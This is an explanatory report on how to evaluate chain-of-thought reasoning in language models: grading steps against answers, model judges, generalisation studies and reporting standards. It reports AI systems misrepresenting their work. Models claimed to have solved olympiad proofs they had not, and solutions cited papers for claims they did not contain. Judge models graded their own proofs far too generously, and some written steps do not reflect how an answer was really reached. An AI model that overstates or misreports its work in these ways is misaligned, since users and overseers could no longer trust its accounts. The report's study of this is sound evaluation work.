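*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* uses iGSM, a set of synthetic school-style word problems. A generator first decides which quantities depend on which, then writes the problem. In one example, each manatee has 18 of a certain organ, and the number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that, or 21. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts, and 21 + 18 = 16.

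Because the generator keeps a record of every dependency, a program can check four things:

- each step uses only quantities that an earlier step defined;
- each step uses exactly the inputs that the problem requires;
- the arithmetic is right;
- the last step defines the quantity in the question.

The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, from scratch. Its training solutions were all valid, contained no unnecessary steps and took at most 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems of each length:

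| Operations | Right answer | Right answer and valid steps | Share of right answers with invalid steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

The model's accuracy fell on longer problems, and so did the share of its right answers that had valid steps, which accuracy alone doesn't measure. A second training run scored about ten points lower on the longest problems, but 68% of its right answers had valid steps, the same share as in the first run. Doubling the training raised that share only to 71%.

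Of the 750 right answers with invalid steps on problems with 23 operations, about half were invalid because of their form, usually because the program couldn't parse the text. Some of these failures were trivial, such as a capital U where the model had defined a lowercase u. The other half had no errors of form or arithmetic, but nearly all of them used the wrong quantity in a step. In most of those cases, the wrong quantity happened to have the same value as the right one or gave the same result. In most of the rest, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.

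The design makes such luck unusually common, because two quantities often coincide when there are only 23 possible values, and about 15% of the problems have the answer 0. The 31.6% is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary mathematics or for large models, and the researchers warn against extrapolating to frontier systems. The rise with length is more likely to hold in those settings, because it appeared even though the model had never been shown an invalid solution.

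### What counts as a wrong step

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied much stronger models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those contained a false step. Requiring valid steps as well as a right answer lowered accuracy from 65% to 55%.

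The researchers counted any false claim, whether or not the answer relied on it. When they went through the 24 cases, they found that:

- eight errors were in an exploratory attempt or the model later corrected them;
- seven were in side remarks;
- seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the answer;
- two undermined the argument for the answer.

In one of the last two, the question was whether fitting a mute to a violin raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is a different quantity from frequency, but the frequency also falls, so the answer was right.

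Other graders use more lenient rules. *OPV* (2025), which describes a trained step checker, gives instructions to accept a step if the solution later corrects it properly. Under that rule, most of the eight exploratory or corrected errors would probably pass, and the share of right answers with a wrong step would fall from 16% to about 10%. The share is 1.3% if the grader counts only errors that the answer depends on. Such a percentage means little unless the evaluator states the rule.

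### Competition problems

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) counts a missing justification as an error, which Yeadon and colleagues didn't. Its benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new problems by medalists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each asks for the best constant in an inequality or for the relation between two expressions, such as "≤", so a program or model can check the answer. Four model judges then each check the solution for one flaw: generalising from a few examples, skipping a needed argument, using rough decimals where exact values matter, or miscalculating.

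| Model | Right answer | Right answer and no flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |

Of these four models, o3 ranks last on answers alone but first when the steps are also graded. Across all the models tested, 85% of solutions had a logical gap and 60% generalised from examples, while only 7% had a calculation error. Many of the right answers probably came from trying a few values and assuming the pattern held, which often works for this type of question.

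Judging errors can't explain a drop as large as Grok's. If each of the four judges wrongly rejected a tenth of sound solutions, independently of the others, about 66% of sound solutions would still pass all four, and Grok's true figure would be about 9% instead of 6%. The 10,000-token limit is a bigger problem for the other scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7% of the problems correctly under that limit, but passed every judge on 43% of a 40-problem sample in a separate experiment. With a higher limit, o3 reached about 31%.

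*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) became a standard citation for the gap between answers and proofs, though its models, like those above, are now old. It tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. Two experts marked each solution out of seven. The best of 11 models, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven averaged 2 points or fewer, at a time when leading models rivalled top students in competitions that need only a numerical answer. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem.

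### Research problems

That gap soon narrowed. In July 2025, four months after the first version of *Proof or Bluff?*, Google DeepMind announced that a version of Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the IMO (cited in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, 2025).

Mathematicians then tested AI systems on research problems in a project called First Proof, which uses questions that its contributors have solved but not published. In the first round, in February 2026, the systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. The round had no formal grading, and the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check.

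Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 expert referees for the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*. Four systems produced 39 solutions to ten new problems, and two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The best single system solved six or seven, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, and GPT-5.5 Pro on its own solved four or five. AI systems have since solved well-known open problems, so these results describe the public models of June 2026 rather than what AI can do now.

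The scores are ranges because some solutions were not clearly a pass or a fail. A solution with a real error could still pass if the referee was confident that any mathematician in the field could fix it and did not need to check the correction. A pass in First Proof is therefore a slightly lower standard than every step being valid.

Answer-only grading would have been almost useless here because four of the ten problems ask for a yes or no, or for a proof or disproof, and guessing would get about half of those right. Most of the others ask for a proof of a stated result. The referees also found that solutions often covered routine parts in great detail but gave little detail on the hardest step, sometimes calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain the claim. One rejected solution relied on a false lemma that it attributed to published work, and the referees constructed a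 counterexample to the lemma.

### How reliable are the graders?

Grading answers is comparatively easy. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports that a small model that compared answers with a key made only three mistakes on a set of constructed cases, all on empty answers. But answer keys can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer incorrect or physically defective for 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely.

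Human experts are still the standard for grading steps, but they often disagree about details. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. Expert grading is also slow and expensive. First Proof brought its referees together for two days to review 39 solutions.

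Model judges are cheaper than human experts but less accurate. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct proofs from the 2025 USA olympiad and compared marks from 0 to 7. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical marks and about 0 for chance, and it penalises large differences most. Two experts reached 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own.

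Some judges are also too generous or biased. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade its own olympiad proofs, it awarded 19.5 points where the experts had given 0.9. The judge closest to the experts, o4-mini, favoured solutions by OpenAI's models. In IneqMath, three of the four step judges matched human labels at least 91% of the time, but the calculation judge matched them only 71%.

A more basic problem is that model judges rely on the final answer. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the physics solutions. When the judges also saw the correct answer, they caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer. They showed no sign of improvement on solutions with a right answer but a false step, where a step grader is most needed.

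The researchers then gave seven of the judges solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were known to be correct. The share of these solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. Even Anthropic's Fable 5, the most accurate judge without an answer key, flagged 83% of them with no key but only 19% with the false one. When a false key contradicted a sound solution, judges usually blamed an error-free step in the middle of the argument.

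Small error rates matter when unsound right answers are rare. Without a key, Fable 5 caught 73% of flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 4% of sound ones. If 2% of right answers really rested on a bad step, a judge with those rates would flag

0.02 × 73% + 0.98 × 4% ≈ 5%,

and most of its flags would be false alarms.

Developers also train models, called process reward models, to score each step of a solution. Ospanov and colleagues used two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to choose the best of 16 gradings by a larger model. Their choices agreed with the experts better than a majority vote did in only two of eight comparisons. The process reward models were judging another model's grading, so they may do better on the kind of solutions they were trained on.

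A proof assistant such as Lean avoids most of these problems because it accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. However, someone must first write the problem and the proof in a formal language. Sheng and colleagues point out that this takes specialist skill, and Petrov and colleagues note that a minor slip can cause an otherwise valid proof to be rejected. The formal statement must also match the original problem. Because Lean checks only the formal version, a model's explanation in English can still contain errors.

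### What the steps leave open

Valid steps can still be a post hoc explanation, so even a perfect step grader couldn't establish how the model found its answer. In the olympiad study, the experts read only the finished proofs, not the preceding chains of thought, so a high mark shows that a model can write a sound proof but not how it found that proof.

Neat, valid steps can also make a model seem to have planned more than it did. The iGSM model almost never computed a quantity it didn't need, which other researchers had taken as a sign that such models plan ahead. But in every training problem, the question was about the last quantity in the chain. Changing only the quantity asked about in 20-operation problems raised the share of right answers with unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the last quantity, as if the model were still partly answering the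 usual question.

A model can write an invalid step even when its internal computation is sound. In one iGSM solution, the model wrote a multiplication by q, which it had just calculated to be 13, but substituted 0. That was the value of the quantity it should have named, so the number was right even though the written step was wrong.

In a further experiment, the researchers scrambled the first tenth of the sentences in every training solution. The model trained on these solutions also began its own with scrambled text, so none of them passed the checker. It still answered 98.5% of the 15-operation problems correctly, compared with 24.7% for a model trained to give only the answer.

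## Do the gains survive when the problems are changed or new?

Models that write out steps keep most of their accuracy when someone changes the names and numbers in a problem or writes a new one of the same kind. They often fail when a problem is much longer than those in their training data or has a different structure. The best-known studies measured accuracy only with written steps, so they don't directly show how much of the gain over answering without steps remained. In 2026, AI systems also solved mathematical problems that had no published answer, so they can't have recalled one.

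### What should shrink

Changing the numbers in a problem can reveal that a model has memorised the answer, but not that it has learned a template. A model that had learned to "halve the first number, then add" would still solve the problem about Natalia's clips if 48 friends became 86, but it might fail if the problem gave May's sales and asked for April's.

An evaluator who wants to know whether the gain survives also needs direct answers to the altered problems. If C and D are accuracy with chain of thought and with direct answers on the original problems, and C′ and D′ are the same quantities on the altered ones, the gain changes by

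(C′ − D′) − (C − D).

If changing the problems lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% with chain-of-thought prompting and from 40% to 20% without it, the gain from prompting grows from 50 points to 60 even though both scores fall. This could happen if the model had memorised final answers, which help most when it answers without writing out steps.

A few of the studies described earlier ran both conditions on new problems. The gain didn't shrink on Ku's newer law school test, though that had only 77 questions, and it was large on Greenblatt's new competition problems. In Valmeekam and colleagues' maze experiment, the small model kept most of the benefit of correct search logs in mazes with long corridors but lost it in caves with loops.

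### New problems of the same kind

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models had overfitted to GSM8K, meaning that they did better on its questions than on equally hard new ones. People wrote the new questions, a set of 1,205 called GSM1k, in the same style and without help from a language model.

The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes and 4.1 old ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

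The largest drops from GSM8k to GSM1k were about 8 points. Most versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models scored lower on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to lose more points on GSM1k (a rank correlation of 0.36), which suggests that some had partly memorised it. Contamination doesn't fully explain the drops, though. One model with a large drop assigned the test text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models, whose training data did contain a few GSM8K questions, hardly dropped. The researchers suspect that some developers trained on similar problems, or picked the version of their model that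 scored best on GSM8K.

All of these models saw worked examples and wrote out steps, so the main comparison has no direct-answer scores. Still, if accuracy with steps falls by 8 points and direct-answer accuracy doesn't rise, the gain from chain of thought shrinks by at most 8 points. For comparison, that gain was 30 points or more on GSM8K for the large models of 2022.

Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so later models may have trained on it. GPT-6 Astra scored 97% on these problems without written steps, but it could have memorised some of the answers.

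### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered existing problems instead. The researchers, mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. These are results for four of the 25 models:

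| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 35.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as a sign that models copy patterns of reasoning from their training data and can't do genuine logical reasoning.

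The drops in the second column are weak evidence for that. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points, but the original significance test treated it as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results would not be significant under the assumptions of *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a critique by Ivanova and colleagues in ICLR Blogposts. Most models lost accuracy, but they all answered the same 100 original questions, so an unusually easy selection would have raised all their original scores.

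Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open-weight models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a Python program instead of a written solution.

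Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated the objection about larger numbers and found that models such as Gemma 2 9B could do separate calculations of this size almost perfectly. But a model that can multiply 86 by 12 as a separate question may still get it wrong in the middle of a word problem.

Extra clauses lower accuracy much more for the small models. However, a question with two more conditions is harder for any solver, and accuracy might have fallen even more with direct answers. All of the study's runs used chain-of-thought prompting with eight worked examples, so it can't show whether the gain from that prompting shrank or grew.

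### An irrelevant clause

Adding irrelevant clauses caused the biggest drops in accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same question without the extra clause generally didn't prevent this error.

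*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, reran Apple's irrelevant-clause test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for the post's 945 test questions. The models' scores dropped about as much as in the original study. The post then used GPT-5.5 to filter out questions whose added clause was not truly irrelevant, which left only 117. On those questions, scores dropped by 0 to 2 points, too small a change to distinguish from zero.

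One rejected clause said that officials had reviewed three of a player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. A careful reader could reasonably change the total, so many of the supposed failures may have been sensible readings of a badly written question.

The filter is likely to make the test easier, because a model will tend to reject the clauses that confuse models. But the drop was still close to zero when a second model acted as judge and kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, so this is less of a concern.

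Ambiguity also doesn't explain all of the original errors. One problem gives the current prices of some school supplies, asks what Liam should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. The rerun suggests that newer models rarely make this kind of mistake when the clause is clearly irrelevant.

### Models trained only on letter puzzles

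Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what a commercial model has seen in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch on short strings of letters. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and learned two operations:

- replace each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR;
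- move every letter one place to the left and the first to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

Each problem applied two operations in a row to a string, and the model wrote down the result of the first before giving its answer. On combinations from its training data, it got 100% of the problems completely right. When it was trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, it got 0.01% right. Accuracy this close to zero with steps leaves no room for a gain on the new combination, so a direct-answer baseline isn't needed.

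A model can reach the right answer through the wrong steps. One experiment used two operations, replacing a word's letters and moving them, that give the same result in either order. With APPLE, replacing the letters first gives NCCYR and then CCYRN, while moving them first gives PPLEA and then CCYRN. A model that had trained on only one order got every answer right when asked for the other, but it always wrote the wrong intermediate string because it still used the order it had trained on.

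Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to produce four. Models trained on one number of steps failed on others. However, the models quickly learned an unfamiliar combination when examples of it made up just about 0.015% of the data for further training.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning works on problems close to the training data and becomes fragile beyond them. They support this with a bound on the average error on test problems:

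R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here R_train is the average error on n training examples and B is the largest possible error on one problem. Δ measures how different the two sets of problems are, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap), and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The formula limits the error, but it doesn't show that the error must grow as the problems become less familiar. A solver that reasoned without ever making a mistake would satisfy it too. Once Δ reaches one half, the bound is at least B, which no solver's error can exceed anyway.

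The experiments are better evidence than the bound, but it is unclear how far they apply to large models. A model trained on only three combinations of two operations is unlikely to learn to combine operations freely, whereas a large language model has seen a huge variety of procedures described in words, often in new combinations. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on the letter problems. Those models had given random answers before fine-tuning, so the result mainly shows what a model learns from a narrow set of examples. The researchers acknowledge that their setting may not capture the variety of natural language, and that they can't measure how far a test question is from a commercial model's training data.

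### Puzzles that get longer

Length is easier to test in large models, because some puzzles can be made longer without changing their rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), another Apple study, used four such puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

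The researchers turned to puzzles because they couldn't interpret their results on competition mathematics. With equal token budgets, models with and without thinking did about equally well on MATH-500, but thinking helped on the 2024 AIME exams and helped more on the 2025 ones. People had found the 2025 exams easier, so contamination of the older questions may have hidden some of the benefit of thinking.

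On the puzzles, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The results fell into three regimes:

- on small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better;
- on medium ones, thinking helped;
- on large ones, accuracy fell to zero with or without it.

Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or a second puzzle, Checker Jumping, didn't help. The models without thinking still had to write out every move, so the comparison has no direct-answer baseline and instead measures the benefit of a long chain of thought over a shorter one.

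Much of this pattern could come from occasional slips. Suppose a model gets each move right 98% of the time without thinking and 99.5% of the time with it, and one wrong move ruins the solution. With three disks (7 moves), it would succeed 87% of the time without thinking and 97% with it. With six disks (63 moves), the figures would be 28% and 73%. With ten disks (1,023 moves), both would be below 1%. The gain would rise from 10 points to 45 and then fall below 1 point, even though the model worked the same way throughout.

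A constant error rate per move can't explain everything, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. In River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, the model typically failed around the fourth move of an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

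### The replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, raised two main objections to the study. First, the study marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing with six or more pairs, which is impossible when the boat holds three people. Second, a full list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi can exceed the 64,000-token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 13 disks would need around 82,000 tokens.

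The first objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases, though they point out that the models were already failing with three pairs. The second objection explains less, because the collapse came at seven to nine disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the first mistake usually came around the 40th or 50th move. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit, but argues that they stopped early rather than running out of room. Some had written that they would stop to avoid making the list too long, but stopping early can't explain a wrong move near the start of the list.

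Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The models could evidently produce the procedure as code, even though they couldn't carry it out step by step for that long. But this program appears in many textbooks, so the test can't distinguish understanding from recall. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar argument for not letting models use tools.

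Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked it for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, so output length was no longer a problem. In Tower of Hanoi, it still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. The model reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

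All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the problem sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to current models. The difference between knowing a procedure and carrying it out still matters when interpreting a score. A model that fails at move 40 may have worked out the first 39 moves rather than recalled them. If it prints the right program, it may be relying on a procedure it was taught and might not be able to find a new one.

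### Problems that nobody had solved

Problems with no known answer are a stronger test of whether a model can find something new. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026. Later that year, AI systems proved other open conjectures, and a computer checked some of the proofs step by step.

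The models can't have recalled these answers, because nobody had published them. They are also much less likely to have followed a familiar template than they would be on a school word problem. The proofs may well use known techniques, but the system still had to find a combination that solved a problem experts had failed to solve. Mirzadeh and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean taking logical steps towards a new goal, and it is hard to describe this as anything but reasoning in that sense. This contradicts the general claim that language models can only repeat patterns of reasoning from their training data.

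However, these successes don't show that any particular benchmark score is free of inflation, because a model can prove a new theorem and still have memorised half of an old test. They also don't show how often such systems fail, since a single proof counts as a success no matter how many other problems the system couldn't solve.

They are also weak evidence about chain-of-thought prompting itself. They come from heavily trained reasoning models that can work on a problem at great length, which is very different from adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt in 2022. We also can't calculate a CoT gain, because the answer is a proof and a model can't give a proof without writing the steps.

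Like a proof that experts have marked, a computer-checked proof also doesn't show how the model found it.

In the Quanta essay, John Pavlus describes "intellectual whiplash" over how scientists interpret these systems and calls the science "far from settled". Researchers at Apple credibly argued that the models' reasoning was an illusion, and soon afterwards reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model can find a short, original argument and still make a mistake in a routine list of 255 moves.

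## What should an evaluator run and report?

An evaluator should first decide what claim the score has to support. One set of answers with chain of thought is enough to estimate how often users will get a right answer. To measure what the written steps add, the evaluator also needs direct answers to the same questions, ideally collected both by asking the model to answer directly and by preventing it from writing steps first. To support a claim about the steps themselves, the evaluator has to grade them, or change the prompt or the steps and see how the answer changes.

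### Matching the test to the claim

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. It advises them to decide why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and measure its separate parts separately. A score with chain of thought mixes several such parts, and each claim about it needs its own test:

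| Claim | What to run | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do at its best | The strongest prompt, reasoning setting and number of attempts the evaluator can find | How often ordinary users will get that result |
| What users will get | The prompt, reasoning setting and limits of the deployed product | What a more skilled user could get |
| What the written steps add | Chain-of-thought, requested and forced answers to the same questions | Why the steps help |
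| Whether the ability carries over | Altered or new questions, with direct answers too if the claim is about the gain | Performance on very different problems |
| Whether the solutions are sound | Step grading of the right answers | How the model found them |
| Whether the steps explain the answer | Changes to the prompt and to the steps, with controls | Influences that nobody tested for |

The same model can score very differently under the best settings and everyday ones. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which coordinates the network in 2026, reports in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that members agree an evaluation's objective should decide whether it tests best-case performance or performance in expected use.

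Tests for dangerous capabilities need to measure a model's best performance, because someone who wants to misuse it won't stop at the default settings. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how its researchers look for that upper limit by giving the model tools, breaking tasks into parts or picking the best of several replies. Their checklist also includes trying every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought. Research cited in the protocol estimates that such techniques help about as much as using 5 to 20 times more computation in training.

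Searching for the best prompt can itself inflate a score. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts, each on a fresh set of 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 80% with all of them. The best prompt will score about 86% on average by chance alone. The bias is smaller, but doesn't disappear, if all ten prompts are tested on the same questions, because their scores then rise and fall together.

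NAAIMES describes tuning on the questions used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. It therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets, with two to five questions for exploring, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. With 1,000 questions, that split leaves only 200 to 300 for the final score, and a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about five points. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. An evaluator who is only choosing among a few prompts could tune on 200 questions and keep the other 800 for the final score.

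Models don't all need the same prompt. NAAIMES holds that scoring should be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. A prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about that model's ability. But a comparison of two models at their best is fair only if the evaluator has searched equally hard for good prompts and settings for both. Comparing Gemini Ultra's score using 32 chains of thought with GPT-4's five-example score was misleading for this reason.

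### Why a score without steps is not always purer

For several of the claims in the table, removing the written steps and reporting what the model can do without them would give the wrong answer, even though the steps can raise a score a lot.

On problems like Greenblatt's, a dangerous-capability test that allowed only immediate answers would miss half of what Claude Opus 4.5 can do. A forecast for users based on such answers would be just as inaccurate if the product writes steps by default. A test of whether solutions are sound would have no steps to grade.

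Asking for direct answers removes the points a model gains from writing out steps, but memorised answers, leaked answers and odd answer options can still inflate its score.

A direct score is the right one when the claim is about how well a model answers without first writing out its reasoning. For example, a company may need replies within a fraction of a second, or a safety team may want to know how much a model can work out without leaving text that a monitor could read. Some recent models only answer this way. Ariel and colleagues mention "decision models", which score a fixed set of options in a single pass and return no text.

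### Choosing a baseline for the gain

Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither the requested nor the forced baseline is right for every purpose. If the practical alternative to chain of thought is asking for a short answer, the requested baseline measures what someone would gain by switching. The forced baseline comes closer to comparing answers with and without written reasoning, though starting the reply for the model can change its answers in other ways.

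A team that doesn't know which of two kinds of direct answer it will use can split a small trial between them. The researchers simulated this for a team that could afford chain of thought on one model in three and had 100 baseline calls available for each model. They measured how many points of gain the team would lose per chosen model if it ended up using the baseline that made its choice look worse. On GSM8K, the loss was 1.83 points with a split trial and 2.78 with the better of the two unsplit trials. Splitting also gave a smaller loss on the other three benchmarks, and it needed no extra calls.

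The long-answer share, w, takes even less work to measure because it requires no answer key. On mathematics, w from 50 questions correlated at 0.99 with w from the full run. It can also improve a choice based on the wrong kind of gain. When the team in the simulation had only forced-baseline gains but would ask its models for short answers, it lost 13.2 points per chosen model on MATH-500 compared with the best possible choice. Multiplying each gain by 1 − w cut the loss to 0.8 points. On GSM8K, the loss fell from 9.8 to 2.4 points.

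Before relying on w, the evaluator should read some of the long answers to see whether they contain any reasoning, since most of those on HotpotQA did not.

Evaluators should also report the exact wording of the request. Ariel and colleagues tried four wordings, and w changed by at least 0.2 between wordings for 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500. In all of these models, accuracy on requested answers rose with w, while forced accuracy stayed flat. A reader who knows only that the evaluator "asked for a direct answer" therefore can't tell how much reasoning the baseline contained.

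### Testing the steps

An evaluator who grades steps should define what counts as a wrong step, and should not show a model judge the official answer, since judges rely on it. NAAIMES also recommends checking any model judge against human judgements on a representative sample. For step grading, the sample should include right answers with wrong steps, which are rare and hard to catch.

Whether the steps explain the answer is a separate question, and no single test settles it. Barez and colleagues match three kinds of unfaithfulness to the tests that can reveal them, and judge what the steps are still good for in each case:

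- Planted hints and reordered options can show that a cue drove the answer. Steps that justify such an answer are actively misleading, because they describe a decision process other than the real one.
- Close reading can reveal a silent correction, where the text contradicts itself but the answer is right. These steps are partly useful, although the route they describe may be wrong.
- Only a study of the network's internal activity can reveal a hidden shortcut behind consistent steps, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding 36 and 59. The steps leave something out but need not be false, so they can be useful with further checks.

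The same researchers suggest testing whether a statement in the chain is relevant by replacing it with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, they infer that the statement didn't matter. That inference fails if the model can redo the work after the change. If the model is given a finished chain, the evaluator needs Garcia's controls for where the answer appears in the chain.

A model that passes all these tests could still be influenced by something none of them covers, so the evaluator can conclude only that they tested for certain influences and found none above a stated size. The measures may also be unreliable. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) proposes a framework for checking existing measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness.

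Many researchers have still relied on the steps as an explanation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from each. In 217 papers, a central claim depended on the chain showing how the model reached its answer, and 31 of those relied on this for safety or deployment. The practice was more common in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37), though these groups are small and GPT-4o may have misclassified some papers. Barez and colleagues want researchers who make such claims to report faithfulness tests, but they still support using chains of thought for communication and monitoring.

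### The minimum report

To interpret a score, readers need some basic facts about how the evaluator got it. *What information should AI evaluators share?* (advice from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, published by Canada's innovation department, ISED) sets a minimum of five things to disclose: the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest.

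The table lists what a report on chain of thought needs. The last column shows whether NAAIMES or ISED asks for it.

| Item | What to state | In the guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, with any worked examples and system prompt | Yes |
| Reasoning setting | On, off or the effort level, and whether the model still wrote steps when it was off | The setting only |
| Token limit | The limit, and the share of replies that hit it | Only as a general setting |
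| Samples and voting | Attempts per question, and how they became one result | Yes |
| Extraction rule | The rule or code that finds the answer, and how often it found none | The rule only |
| Cost | Tokens or money per question in each condition | Only for planning |
| Direct answers | Requested or forced, with any opening written for the model | No |
| Long-answer share (w) | One figure per model, and the length that counts as long | No |
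| Uncertainty | An interval for every score and every difference | Yes, for scores |

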